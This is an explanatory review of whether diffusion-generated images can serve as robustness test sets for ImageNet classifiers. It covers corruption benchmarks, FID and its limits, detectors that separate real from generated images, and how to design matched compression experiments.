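# Diffusion-Generated Images as a Test Set for Image Classifier Robustness

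## What a generated test set is and what robustness means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tennis ball". Developers usually test a classifier on photographs much like the ones it was trained on, and a good score on them gives little idea of how it will do on a school bus in heavy snow or a photograph degraded by strong compression. Robustness research measures how far accuracy falls under such changes.

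Researchers have recently begun to take test images from diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion is a common choice. When researchers write a description such as "a backpack in the wheat field", they know the image's main object in advance. They can also generate thousands more images, including combinations that people rarely photograph. But they mostly care about photographs, so the value of generated images as a test depends on whether classifiers respond to them as they do to photographs.

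### Testing a classifier

Most of this work concerns classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). They found candidate photographs by searching image search engines for class names and synonyms in several languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the object. A later check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.

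The test itself is simple. The classifier gives every class a score for each validation image, and the tester compares the top-scoring class with the label. The share of images on which the two agree is the accuracy, and on unaltered images it is the clean accuracy. (The original contest accepted a list of guesses for each image. Robustness papers mostly count only the top one.)

### Corruptions and nuisance shifts

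One way to make test images harder is to apply a corruption, an algorithm that alters the pixels of an existing image. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines common corruptions as perturbations that change an image's appearance without changing its semantic content. The standard set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) and made from the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 corrupted versions. One of the digital corruptions is JPEG compression, which discards image information to save space and leaves visible artefacts at strong settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the whole set as lightly compressed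 JPEG files, so even the images with Gaussian noise have slight compression damage.

A nuisance shift changes what the picture shows (the background, style, weather, texture or material) but not the object's class. For example, ImageNet-C draws snow over a finished photograph, which is a corruption, whereas a bus photographed on a snowy street is a nuisance shift, because the ground, the light and the visible parts of the bus also change. With a corruption, the tester can compare results on the same photograph before and after. Real images with a nuisance shift rarely have an unshifted version, so the tester has to compare averages over two sets of different pictures, which may also differ in unintended ways.

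Two sets of real images with nuisance shifts recur in this literature. For the first, *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, in one of four rooms, from one of three viewpoints and in one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping classes, the paper reports a 40-45% drop in performance for six ImageNet models released between 2012 and 2018. This probably means percentage points, because the paper marks the drop on a chart of accuracy.

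ImageNet-R, introduced by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery, tattoos, toys and line drawings. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude such renditions. People made all of these images, though many are not strictly photographs. Generated images raise the question of whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones, and the same paper offers a small precedent. Critics had doubted that results on algorithmic blur predict results on real blur, so Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr and found that results on the two were correlated.

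Several papers call ImageNet-C "synthetic" because an algorithm produced its noise and blur, although every picture in it began as a photograph. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for instance, lists ImageNet-C among its "synthesized" datasets. "Generated" is therefore the safer word for an image that comes from a diffusion model.

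### Measuring the drop

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy after the change, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by clean accuracy, or the share of its original accuracy that the model has lost. The two measures can rank models differently. The figures below come from the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report for one network design, ResNet-50, trained in three ways. The clean images are ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

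| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 49.1 |

Adversarial training means training on images with small distortions computed to fool the network. DeepAugment and AugMix distort the training images in more varied ways that aren't designed to fool it. Measured by accuracy drop, the adversarially trained network looks the most robust of the three, even though it classifies the fewest renditions correctly. Its drop is small largely because it had less accuracy to lose. The relative drop partly corrects for this, and on that measure DeepAugment with AugMix is well ahead.

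Papers call a classifier robust either when its accuracy on altered images is high or when that accuracy is only slightly lower than on the original images. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the first sense, defining corruption robustness as expected accuracy under corruptions drawn at random from a set. Adversarial robustness is instead accuracy in the worst case, against a distortion tailored to the classifier. *Using the Overlapping Score* calls a network robust in the second sense, when its performance on corrupted images stays close to its performance on clean ones.

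ImageNet-C has a summary score for each sense of robustness. The mean corruption error, or mCE, measures the level of error on corrupted images. For each corruption, the tester adds up a model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the baseline, then averages the results over the 15 corruptions. The Relative mCE measures the decline by first subtracting each model's clean error. It differs from the relative drop defined above because it divides by AlexNet's decline, not by the model's own clean accuracy. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

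A single score also doesn't show how accuracy falls as the damage gets more severe. Liu and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against severity, because which model is most accurate can depend on the severity.

### From prompt to pixels

Stable Diffusion uses the method introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest ones often took hundreds of days of processor time. Rombach and colleagues reduced this computation by running diffusion on compressed images. They first trained an autoencoder, which has two networks: an encoder that shrinks an image to a compact grid of numbers (the "latent") and a decoder that rebuilds the pixels from it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid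 with a few numbers in each cell. They trained the autoencoder to rebuild images that look right and have realistic local texture, without requiring an exact copy of every pixel, and the latent leaves out much of the fine detail that people barely notice.

A second network, the denoiser, is trained in this space. The encoder turns an image into a latent, the training program adds a random amount of noise to it, and the denoiser predicts that noise. The denoiser also receives the image's caption as input. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

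To make a new image, the system goes through these steps:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into a series of vectors.
2. A random number generator fills a latent grid with pure noise. A different starting number, or seed, gives a different picture for the same prompt.
3. The denoiser estimates the noise in the grid, and the sampler removes part of it. Layers called cross-attention bring in the prompt here: each location in the grid weighs the prompt's vectors and draws on those that fit it best. This step repeats many times.
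4. At each repetition, guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. In the usual form the denoiser makes one estimate with the prompt, ε(prompt), and one with an empty prompt, ε(empty), and the sampler uses ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]. With w = 1 this is just the estimate with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, and the images tend to match the words more closely and vary less.
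5. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

For example, *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a test set of shifts at graded strengths, used 100 denoising steps and w = 7.5. No photograph, camera or JPEG encoder is involved at this stage, so the new image has no compression history until somebody saves it in a lossy format. Much of its fine detail comes from the decoder, which has to supply what the latent leaves out.

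### The prompt as label

In a generated test set, the label is chosen before the image is made, whereas ImageNet's images were collected first and people then had to determine what they showed. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a test set of deliberately difficult generated images, pairs an object class with a background, texture or material and inserts both into a template such as "A [category] made of [material]". It then uses the class as the correct label for whatever image Stable Diffusion returns.

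Generating a test set saves much of the time and money needed to photograph one. For ObjectNet, 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48% of them, partly because many workers who lacked an object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. At the reported average of 1.5 minutes per object and 10 dollars an hour, the photography alone took roughly 2,400 hours and cost 24,000 dollars. Dünkel and colleagues generated 300 images in 10 to 20 minutes, or two to four seconds each. At that rate, 50,000 images would take 28 to 56 hours of processor time, excluding the extra training needed for their graded shifts. Prompts can also request objects that ObjectNet's method excludes because they are too big, too dangerous or too firmly attached to a wall for workers to pose at home.

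But the model sometimes generates an image that does not show the class named in the prompt. These out-of-class images are especially harmful in a test because they count as mistakes by the classifier even when it correctly names what is in the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore still paid people to check their images, which adds a small cost to labeling by prompt.

### Two uses, and two neighbouring questions

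Some experiments use generated images as stand-ins for photographs. The researcher generates ordinary pictures of each class, applies noise or JPEG compression to them, and measures the drop in accuracy. This works only if the corruption affects generated images and photographs to the same degree. In other experiments, the generated image itself contains the nuisance shift, such as a bench in a swimming pool, and the researcher applies no corruption. The validity of the test then depends on whether the generated scene is as hard to classify as the real one would be, and on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a set of ImageNet photographs, the measured drop mixes the effect of the shift with any effect of moving from photographs to generated images. Using generated images without the shift as the baseline removes much of that problem.

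Testing a classifier on generated images is different from training it on them to improve its accuracy on photographs. Generated images might well improve that accuracy and still be a poor guide to how the classifier will score. Testing is also different from detection, which means using a program to tell generated images from photographs. A detector may rely on a faint trace in the pixels that doesn't affect whether a classifier chooses "bench" or "bucket", so being detectable does not show that generated images are bad test images.

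### What a test set could establish

A researcher could draw three conclusions about photographs from a classifier's score on a generated test set, listed here from boldest to most cautious.

The boldest claim is that the classifier would have about the same accuracy on photographs as on the generated images. Accuracy often differs even between two sets of photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce the ImageNet validation set, in which a wide range of models scored 11 to 14% lower on the new set than on the original. A later analysis put the loss at 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new set was made. If accuracy can change that much on a careful reproduction made of photographs, it could also differ that much between generated images and photographs.

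A more modest conclusion concerns the size of the accuracy drop, where a constant error cancels out. In a hypothetical case, compression lowers a model's accuracy from 76% to 60% on photographs and from 86% to 70% on generated images. The drop is 16 points in both, even though the accuracies are ten points apart. The relative drops still differ slightly, at 21% and 19%, so a researcher has to say which measure should carry over. The conclusion fails if compression does more damage to generated images. If accuracy on them fell from 86% to 56%, the measured drop would be 30 points, nearly twice the true drop.

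The most cautious conclusion is that models rank in the same order on generated images as on photographs. This can hold even if the measured accuracies and drops are wrong, as long as they are wrong in a similar way for every model. Results on real images offer some support, since accuracy on ObjectNet tracks accuracy on ImageNet across the six models even though the gap between the two stays large. A ranking still needs a stated measure, because the adversarially trained network in the table above ranks first by accuracy drop and last by accuracy on renditions. Rankings are also less reliable when models score close together. If the difference between generated images and photographs lowers one model's accuracy by two points more than another's, that may be enough to reverse their order.

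## How generated images differ from photographs before any perturbation

A classifier's accuracy on generated images can differ from its accuracy on photographs before anyone adds noise or compression, even when every generated image looks convincing. The generated set may contain too many tidy, well-lit objects, or the generator may leave a faint trace in the pixels. A systematic difference between generated images and photographs of the same classes is called a distribution gap. Researchers have measured the size of this gap in several ways, often with different results.

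### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual summary of the gap is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. The tester passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers (the features) for each image. The tester then computes the mean of each set's features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which holds the variance of every feature and the degree to which each pair varies together. With photographs as set 1 and generated images as set 2, the distance is

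FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term grows when the averages differ and the second when the spreads differ. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 among photographs, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 among generated images, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower values mean closer agreement.

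The FID formula assumes that each set of features follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement for FID, defines FID as the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two fitted Gaussians. This is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. But real features are often skewed or fall into several clusters, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out, and the formula then compares only their means and covariances. Suppose a feature equals −1 for half the photographs and +1 for the other half, but follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among generated images. The FID is zero, although the two distributions have very different shapes.

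A generator can also get fine detail wrong and still have a low FID. Inception-v3 was trained to recognise objects, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* argues that this kind of training makes features insensitive to texture and sharpness. This insensitivity matters here because JPEG compression mostly alters fine detail.

FID scores are also hard to compare between papers. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on how the images are prepared, which network supplies the features and how many images are used. Estimating such a large covariance matrix usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 images, and even that may be too few. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an example by Bińkowski and colleagues with exactly Gaussian features, in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked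 two distributions in the wrong order. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FID between two random halves of one dataset depends on the dataset, so no fixed value means that two sets of images come from the same distribution.

### Classifiers trained to tell the two apart

Another way to measure the gap is to train a classifier to separate photographs from generated images. If the two sets came from the same distribution, no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. You, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, ran this test on diffusion models with very low FIDs. In theory, the lowest loss that a classifier can reach in this task is log 4 − 2·JSD, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure that is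 zero only when two distributions are identical. (The paper prints the two terms with their signs reversed.)

For the main test, You and colleagues took 100,000 ImageNet photographs and generated as many images with U-ViT-H/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on random crops of these images to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on another 50,000 of each. They repeated this with two other classifier designs and several other generators, including DiT-XL/2 and the smallest and largest EDM2 models. As a control, they tested whether the classifiers could separate two batches from a single generator, and accuracy stayed between 50.1% and 50.8%.

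| Images to separate | FID of the generators | ResNet-50 (%) | ConvNeXt-T (%) | ViT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and U-ViT-H/2 | 2.29 | 99.95 | 99.89 | 98.06 |
| Photographs and EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 99.73 | 86.44 | 95.15 |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 | 2.29 and 2.27 | 99.66 | 97.59 | 86.13 |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 2.91 and 1.81 | 74.91 | 57.35 | 59.57 |

The difference in FID between two models does not always match how easily the classifiers tell their images apart. U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID, yet the classifiers separate their images easily. The two EDM2 models differ clearly in FID, but two of the three classifiers do little better than guessing which model made an image, probably because the models share a design and a training method.

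You et al. also tested 19 graduate students with machine learning experience, who judged 32 pairs of images per task and could zoom in. The classifiers were far better than the students at telling photographs from U-ViT-H/2 images. The students were close to guessing when they compared U-ViT-H/2 with DiT-XL/2 images. They did about as well as the classifiers on the EDM2 pairs, although the students had to choose the higher-quality image, while the classifiers had to name an image's source.

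Robustness researchers mostly use text-to-image models, and You and colleagues also tested three of these. Their classifiers had to identify each image's source as either COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, or one of the models PixArt-α, SDXL and Playground v2.5. With 10,000 training images per source, accuracy was 84 to 93%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A detector can be almost perfectly accurate by relying on a tiny difference. Rafi et al. trained a classifier to separate handwritten digits from the same digits after a blur that people could barely see, and it scored over 90%. You et al. found that a 16 by 16 pixel patch from the centre of an image was enough for 99.8% accuracy, and that their classifier performed poorly only when a filter removed all but the coarsest structure. Most of the usable difference for U-ViT-H/2 therefore lies in fine detail. You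 et al. don't report the file format of either set. ImageNet photographs are mostly JPEGs, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of earlier JPEG compression.

Compression history is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Rafi and colleagues degraded ImageNet photographs and generated images in the same way, and each time trained a new classifier to tell them apart. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Midjourney and Wukong, all several years old. Accuracy was still 78 to 91% when every image was shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, which traces of JPEG compression are unlikely to survive. It was 59 to 69% when each image was reduced to a single pixel, so even overall colour and brightness differ a little. These generators were trained on pictures other than ImageNet, which may explain why the results seem to conflict with the finding that coarse structure is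 hard to tell apart, since that finding came from U-ViT-H/2, which was trained on ImageNet. A test set made with Stable Diffusion probably differs from ImageNet in content and composition as well as in fine detail.

### Stöckl's test over WordNet

*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) reports an early test of an ordinary object classifier on generated images. The images were based on WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into synsets (sets of synonyms with one meaning) and arranges them from general to specific. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. Stöckl used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten images for each of 26,204 synsets, 262,040 in all, which took more than 18 days on one graphics card.

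Of these synsets, 861 are classes in the standard ImageNet test. Stöckl classified their 8,610 images with ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer that scores 88.55% on ImageNet photographs. It recognised an average of 4.16 of the ten images per class, at least one image in 73% of the classes, and all ten in 14%.

| Group | Classes | Mean recognised out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 11 | 7.18 |
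| Vehicles | 61 | 4.95 |
| Fruit | 8 | 4.50 |
| Machines | 14 | 4.14 |
| Tools | 13 | 3.85 |
| Animals | 376 | 2.72 |

The classifier recognised all ten greenhouse images but none of the images in 162 animal classes, which make up roughly 70% of all the classes with no recognised images. Stöckl points to how specific the animal classes are. They lie 12.2 steps down the WordNet hierarchy on average, compared with 10.4 for all the tested classes. When the class is the black-footed ferret, Stable Diffusion may well produce some small weasel-like animal that the classifier has no way to label correctly. But animals explain only part of the shortfall, because the classifier still recognised only about 5.3 out of ten images on average in the remaining classes.

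The prompts probably account for much of the rest. Stöckl used WordNet's definitions without the names, so the prompt for "dog" begins "a member of the genus Canis" and then mentions wolves, domestication and breeds. *Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the synonyms in each synset, and a classifier with lower accuracy on photographs (80.8%) than Stöckl's recognised 68.5% of the resulting images. The two tests differ in other ways, but most obviously in their prompts. Stöckl's results also include the black images that Stable Diffusion's safety filter returns in place of a picture, though these were only 1.76% of the full dataset.

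The 4.16 is therefore best read as a historical figure for one generator and one style of prompt. *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent taxonomy benchmark that tests newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, on WordNet concepts, with each concept's name and definition in the prompt. Four human assessors and GPT-4 favored FLUX and Playground. They rated Stable Diffusion 1.5 poorly, but it had the best average FID, here measured against pictures from Wikimedia Commons. The benchmark doesn't include the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier, so it can't show how many of Stöckl's 162 missing animals a newer generator would get right.

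### Where the gap comes from

Marwood and colleagues looked for the causes in sets of about 1.25 million generated images each, all covering the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Some of the gap comes from ambiguous class names. ImageNet's "drake" is a male duck, but Stable Diffusion returned pictures of the musician. Listing synonyms in the prompt can produce several copies of the object. Sometimes the class name is clear but ImageNet's photographs are unusual. Its "whiskey jug" class contains clay jars with distinctive labels, but the name doesn't restrict a generator to those. Marwood and colleagues reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and rewrote 105 prompts whose only problem was ambiguity. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.2%, closing about 30% of the gap to the classifier's 80.8% on photographs.

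Plain prompts also tend to yield typical pictures with the object alone in the middle. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The FID between Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and COCO photographs with the same captions was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. Of the 24 photographic concepts they compared with this direction, simplicity of composition matched best. The generated images lay about 0.7 standard deviations towards the simple end, with one subject and little clutter. Their variance in a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting was also only 0.56 times that of the photographs. COCO contains many crowded scenes, so the shift relative to ImageNet may be smaller.

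Asking for variety in the prompt doesn't always produce it. Marwood and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for an "extremely small" quail with many other objects visible, and for an "ugly, extremely uncommon" one, but it produced much the same bird each time.

Guidance strengthens this tendency. Marwood and colleagues describe images generated at the default scale of 7.5 as very well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed, unlike ImageNet's photographs. At 2.5 the images are more varied, and at 1.0 most are incoherent. Stronger guidance can raise a quality score for single images even as it makes the set less like photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lee and Kim report that more guidance improves ImageReward, an automatic score based on human preferences, but worsens the FID.

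The generator also produces some images that don't show the requested class. Marwood and colleagues got mostly shapeless objects for "hammer", and screws, nuts and bolts for "nail". Stable Diffusion's autoencoder may also add errors in fine detail.

### Why clean accuracy does not measure realism

Marwood and colleagues' figures show why comparing a classifier's clean accuracy on generated images with its accuracy on photographs fails as a check of realism. They tested two classifiers on the same images. The first, ResNet-RS-152, was trained on ImageNet photographs. The second used CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures to place images and text in a shared feature space, and assigned each image to the class whose prompt was nearest in that space. The table also gives the variety within classes, measured as the mean squared distance of images' CLIP features from their class average,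 rescaled so that ImageNet is 100.

| Test images | Variety | ResNet-RS-152 accuracy (%) | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 100 | 80.8 | 70.1 |
| Generated, guidance 7.5 | 41 | 72.2 | 86.3 |
| Generated, guidance 2.5 | 69 | 59.2 | 74.9 |
| Generated, a different prompt for each image | 84 | 50.9 | 62.4 |

At guidance 7.5, ResNet-RS-152 is 8.6 points less accurate on generated images than on photographs, while CLIP is 16.2 points more accurate. ResNet-RS-152 learned ImageNet's version of each class, such as the labelled clay jars, so it loses accuracy when the generator produces a different one. CLIP has an advantage because Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and Marwood and colleagues classified the images with the same prompts that had produced them. The images are therefore likely to match CLIP's interpretation of the text, even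 where that interpretation is wrong. For "nail", CLIP correctly classified 58% of the ImageNet photographs, but it also labelled 84% of the generated images as nails, although they showed screws and bolts.

In a further comparison, Marwood and colleagues kept CLIP's image features but replaced each class prompt with the average features of that class's ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was then 75.1% on photographs and 76.6% on the images made at guidance 7.5, so the gain shrank from 16.2 points to 1.5. Most of CLIP's improvement therefore seems to come from the match between prompt and image, and little from the generated images being easier to recognise.

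The table also shows that accuracy and realism can move in opposite directions. Lower guidance and varied prompts bring the images' variety closer to ImageNet's but move ResNet-RS-152's accuracy further from its 80.8% on photographs. CLIP's accuracy falls from above its 70.1% on photographs to below it. Some intermediate setting would presumably match that figure exactly, yet the images would still differ from photographs in all the ways described above. For the same reason, neither CLIP's 94 to 96% on the pool from which Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet-D nor ResNet-50's 68% on plain Stable Diffusion images shows how realistic those images are.

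ResNet-RS-152 leads CLIP by 10.7 points on photographs but trails it by 11 to 16 points on all three generated sets, even with no corruption applied. This reversal comes from only one pair of classifiers, and the comparison is unusually unfair because CLIP had the prompts used to generate the images. It still matters because robustness research often compares CLIP with ImageNet-trained networks.

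## Experiments that apply the same damage to generated images and photographs

The most direct way to test whether compression reduces classifier accuracy more on generated images than on photographs is to collect both kinds of image for the same classes, compress them in the same way, and run the same object classifiers on them before and after. A literature search found no study that made this comparison using JPEG compression, blur, noise or resizing. The claim that generated images lose more accuracy under compression is therefore not supported by a matched comparison in any of the sources found.

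Researchers routinely measure classifier accuracy on corrupted photographs. Liu and colleagues, for example, built a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models that includes their accuracy at each level of corruption severity. Nobody seems to have published equivalent results for generated images of the same classes. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers built for other tasks: safety filters, which classify pictures as fit or unfit to show, and detectors, which classify them as generated or not.

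### Safety filters under small perturbations

A safety filter, like an object classifier, has to recognise what a picture shows. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight filters on real and generated images. They searched for 158 keywords in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of images users have made with models such as Stable Diffusion. Three of them labelled the results as safe or unsafe. After they removed the unclear cases, 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones remained.

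They added Gaussian noise to the images and, separately, adversarial perturbations. They capped the change to any pixel value at 0.01, which is 1% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise caused no evident drop in accuracy. Most filters were more vulnerable to the adversarial perturbations on generated images than on photographs, with lower confidence and a larger increase in loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer).

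The same perturbation can do more harm to generated images, but this is weak evidence about compression. An adversarial perturbation exploits the weaknesses of one particular filter, whereas a JPEG encoder alters an image the same way regardless of the classifier. The benchmark has no JPEG test, and its Gaussian noise was probably too faint to reveal a difference.

The two sets of images also differ in style and layout, since many of the Lexica images are artistic renderings or grids of four or nine small pictures. The filters' training data also affects their scores, even on unperturbed images. Qu and colleagues score the filters by F1, which accounts for both missed unsafe images and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect filter. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's own safety filter scored 0.833 on web images and 0.727 on generated ones. A filter trained only on generated images did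 better on generated images (0.815) than on web images (0.692).

Qu and colleagues perturbed only images that a filter had classified correctly, which is worth copying because it prevents higher clean accuracy on one set from producing a larger loss of accuracy by itself.

### Detectors on damaged images

More studies have tested detectors, and some report accuracy on photographs and generated images separately. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors on 3,000 real images, mostly photographs, and 3,000 images from each of six groups of generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They then damaged a copy of the whole set with random JPEG compression, blur, colour changes and resizing.

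The table shows four of the seven detectors, with results for generated images averaged over the six groups. Corvi is a network trained on photographs and generated images. Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose Ours-Sync, which is trained on photographs and copies of them rebuilt by an autoencoder. The other two use features from CLIP.

| Detector | Real, before (%) | Real, after (%) | Generated, before (%) | Generated, after (%) |
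|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 100.0 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| Ours-Sync | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 80.4 |
| Ojha-LDM | 54.2 | 48.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| Cozzolino-LDM | 85.4 | 76.6 | 50.6 | 62.1 |

Six of the seven detectors lost more accuracy on generated images than on real ones, often by a wide margin. The exception is Cozzolino-LDM, whose accuracy on generated images rose by 11.5 points after the damage. The test combines several kinds of damage, so these figures don't isolate the loss from JPEG compression.

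Gangan, Kadan and Lajish (2023) tested JPEG compression on its own in *A Robust Image Forensic Framework Utilizing Multi-Colorspace Enriched Vision Transformer*. Their classifiers sorted images into photographs, computer graphics and the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. The dataset had 4,000 images per class, a fifth of them reserved for testing. Before compression, every model was most accurate on the GAN images. Accuracy on these fell steeply even under slight compression, while accuracy on photographs fell much less and at some settings rose. Accuracy on computer graphics hardly changed. Since computer graphics are also artificial, the steep fall can't be a general property of artificial images. None of the images came from diffusion models, so the result may not apply to Stable Diffusion.

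Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, used 45 newer generators, most of them diffusion models or other recent designs. Most existing detectors failed under slight JPEG compression and often labelled the compressed generated images as real. But Wu and colleagues compressed only the generated images, because most of their photographs were already JPEGs, so their result doesn't show how the same extra compression would affect detection on photographs. Unlike compression, stronger blur increased accuracy on generated images.

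### Why detectors are a weak guide to object recognition

A detector labels each image "real" or "generated", so damage can change its accuracy on each kind of image just by making one label more frequent. Suppose a detector labels an image "real" whenever it finds no trace of a generator. If compression erases every trace, its accuracy is 100% on photographs and 0% on generated images, even though the photographs may have changed just as much.

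Cozzolino-LDM's unusual result probably has a similar explanation. After the damage, it labelled more images of both kinds as generated. The share rose from 14.6% to 23.4% for real images, which lowered its accuracy on them, and from 50.6% to 62.1% for generated images, which raised its accuracy on those.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues traced another such change to the training data of a detector called Ojha-LDM. When they shrank the test images to 256 by 256 pixels, its accuracy on real images rose from 54.2% to 83.6%, while its accuracy on Stable Diffusion images fell from 69.6% to 29.8%. The average of the two fell by only about five points. The generated images in the detector's training set were already 256 by 256 pixels, but the photographs came in many sizes and were resized to match. The detector had apparently learned to treat the marks of shrinking as a sign of a photograph.

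File format can mislead a detector in the same way. *AEROBLADE* (2024) tested detectors on 1,000 difference images, each showing how a generated image differs from a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Half were falsely labelled as real, and the detectors scored about 50%, as expected with meaningless labels. After that half was converted to JPEG at quality 95, a very light compression, the detectors classified it as real. They had learned from training data in which the difference images for photographs were JPEGs and those for generated images were lossless.

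Other results suggest that detectors fail on damaged images largely because they were trained on undamaged ones. In *GenImage* (2023), a benchmark of over a million generated images, detectors were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested on images compressed at JPEG qualities of 65 and 30. Compression strongly affected the standard networks but not CNNSpot, whose training had included JPEG compression and blur. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a new ResNet-50 for each kind of damage to identify an image's source. Accuracy stayed high under moderate damage and well above chance under the most severe, so much of the distinguishing information survives even where an existing detector can no longer use it.

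This problem doesn't arise in the same form for an object classifier, because none of its 1,000 labels refers to an image's origin. If damage makes a generated bench look more like a photograph of a bench, the correct label is still "bench". The detector studies show that some networks respond strongly to the changes compression makes to generated images, but whether object classifiers respond to them is still an open question.

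### What a matched comparison must hold equal

The two sets should contain the same classes, with the same number of images in each. A generator can take an ambiguous class name in the wrong sense, as Marwood and colleagues found, so people should check both sets by the same rule and remove any image that doesn't show its class. The classifier being tested shouldn't do this check, since removing its mistakes from the generated set would raise clean accuracy on that set alone.

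Composition also matters. A small object in a cluttered scene may be harder to recognise after compression than a large, centred one, and generated images tend to show large, centred objects. Researchers could reduce this difference by writing prompts from captions of the photographs. Some detector studies already do this, but Sundara Rajan and colleagues point out that it matches only the meaning of the images, so properties such as resolution and aspect ratio can still differ.

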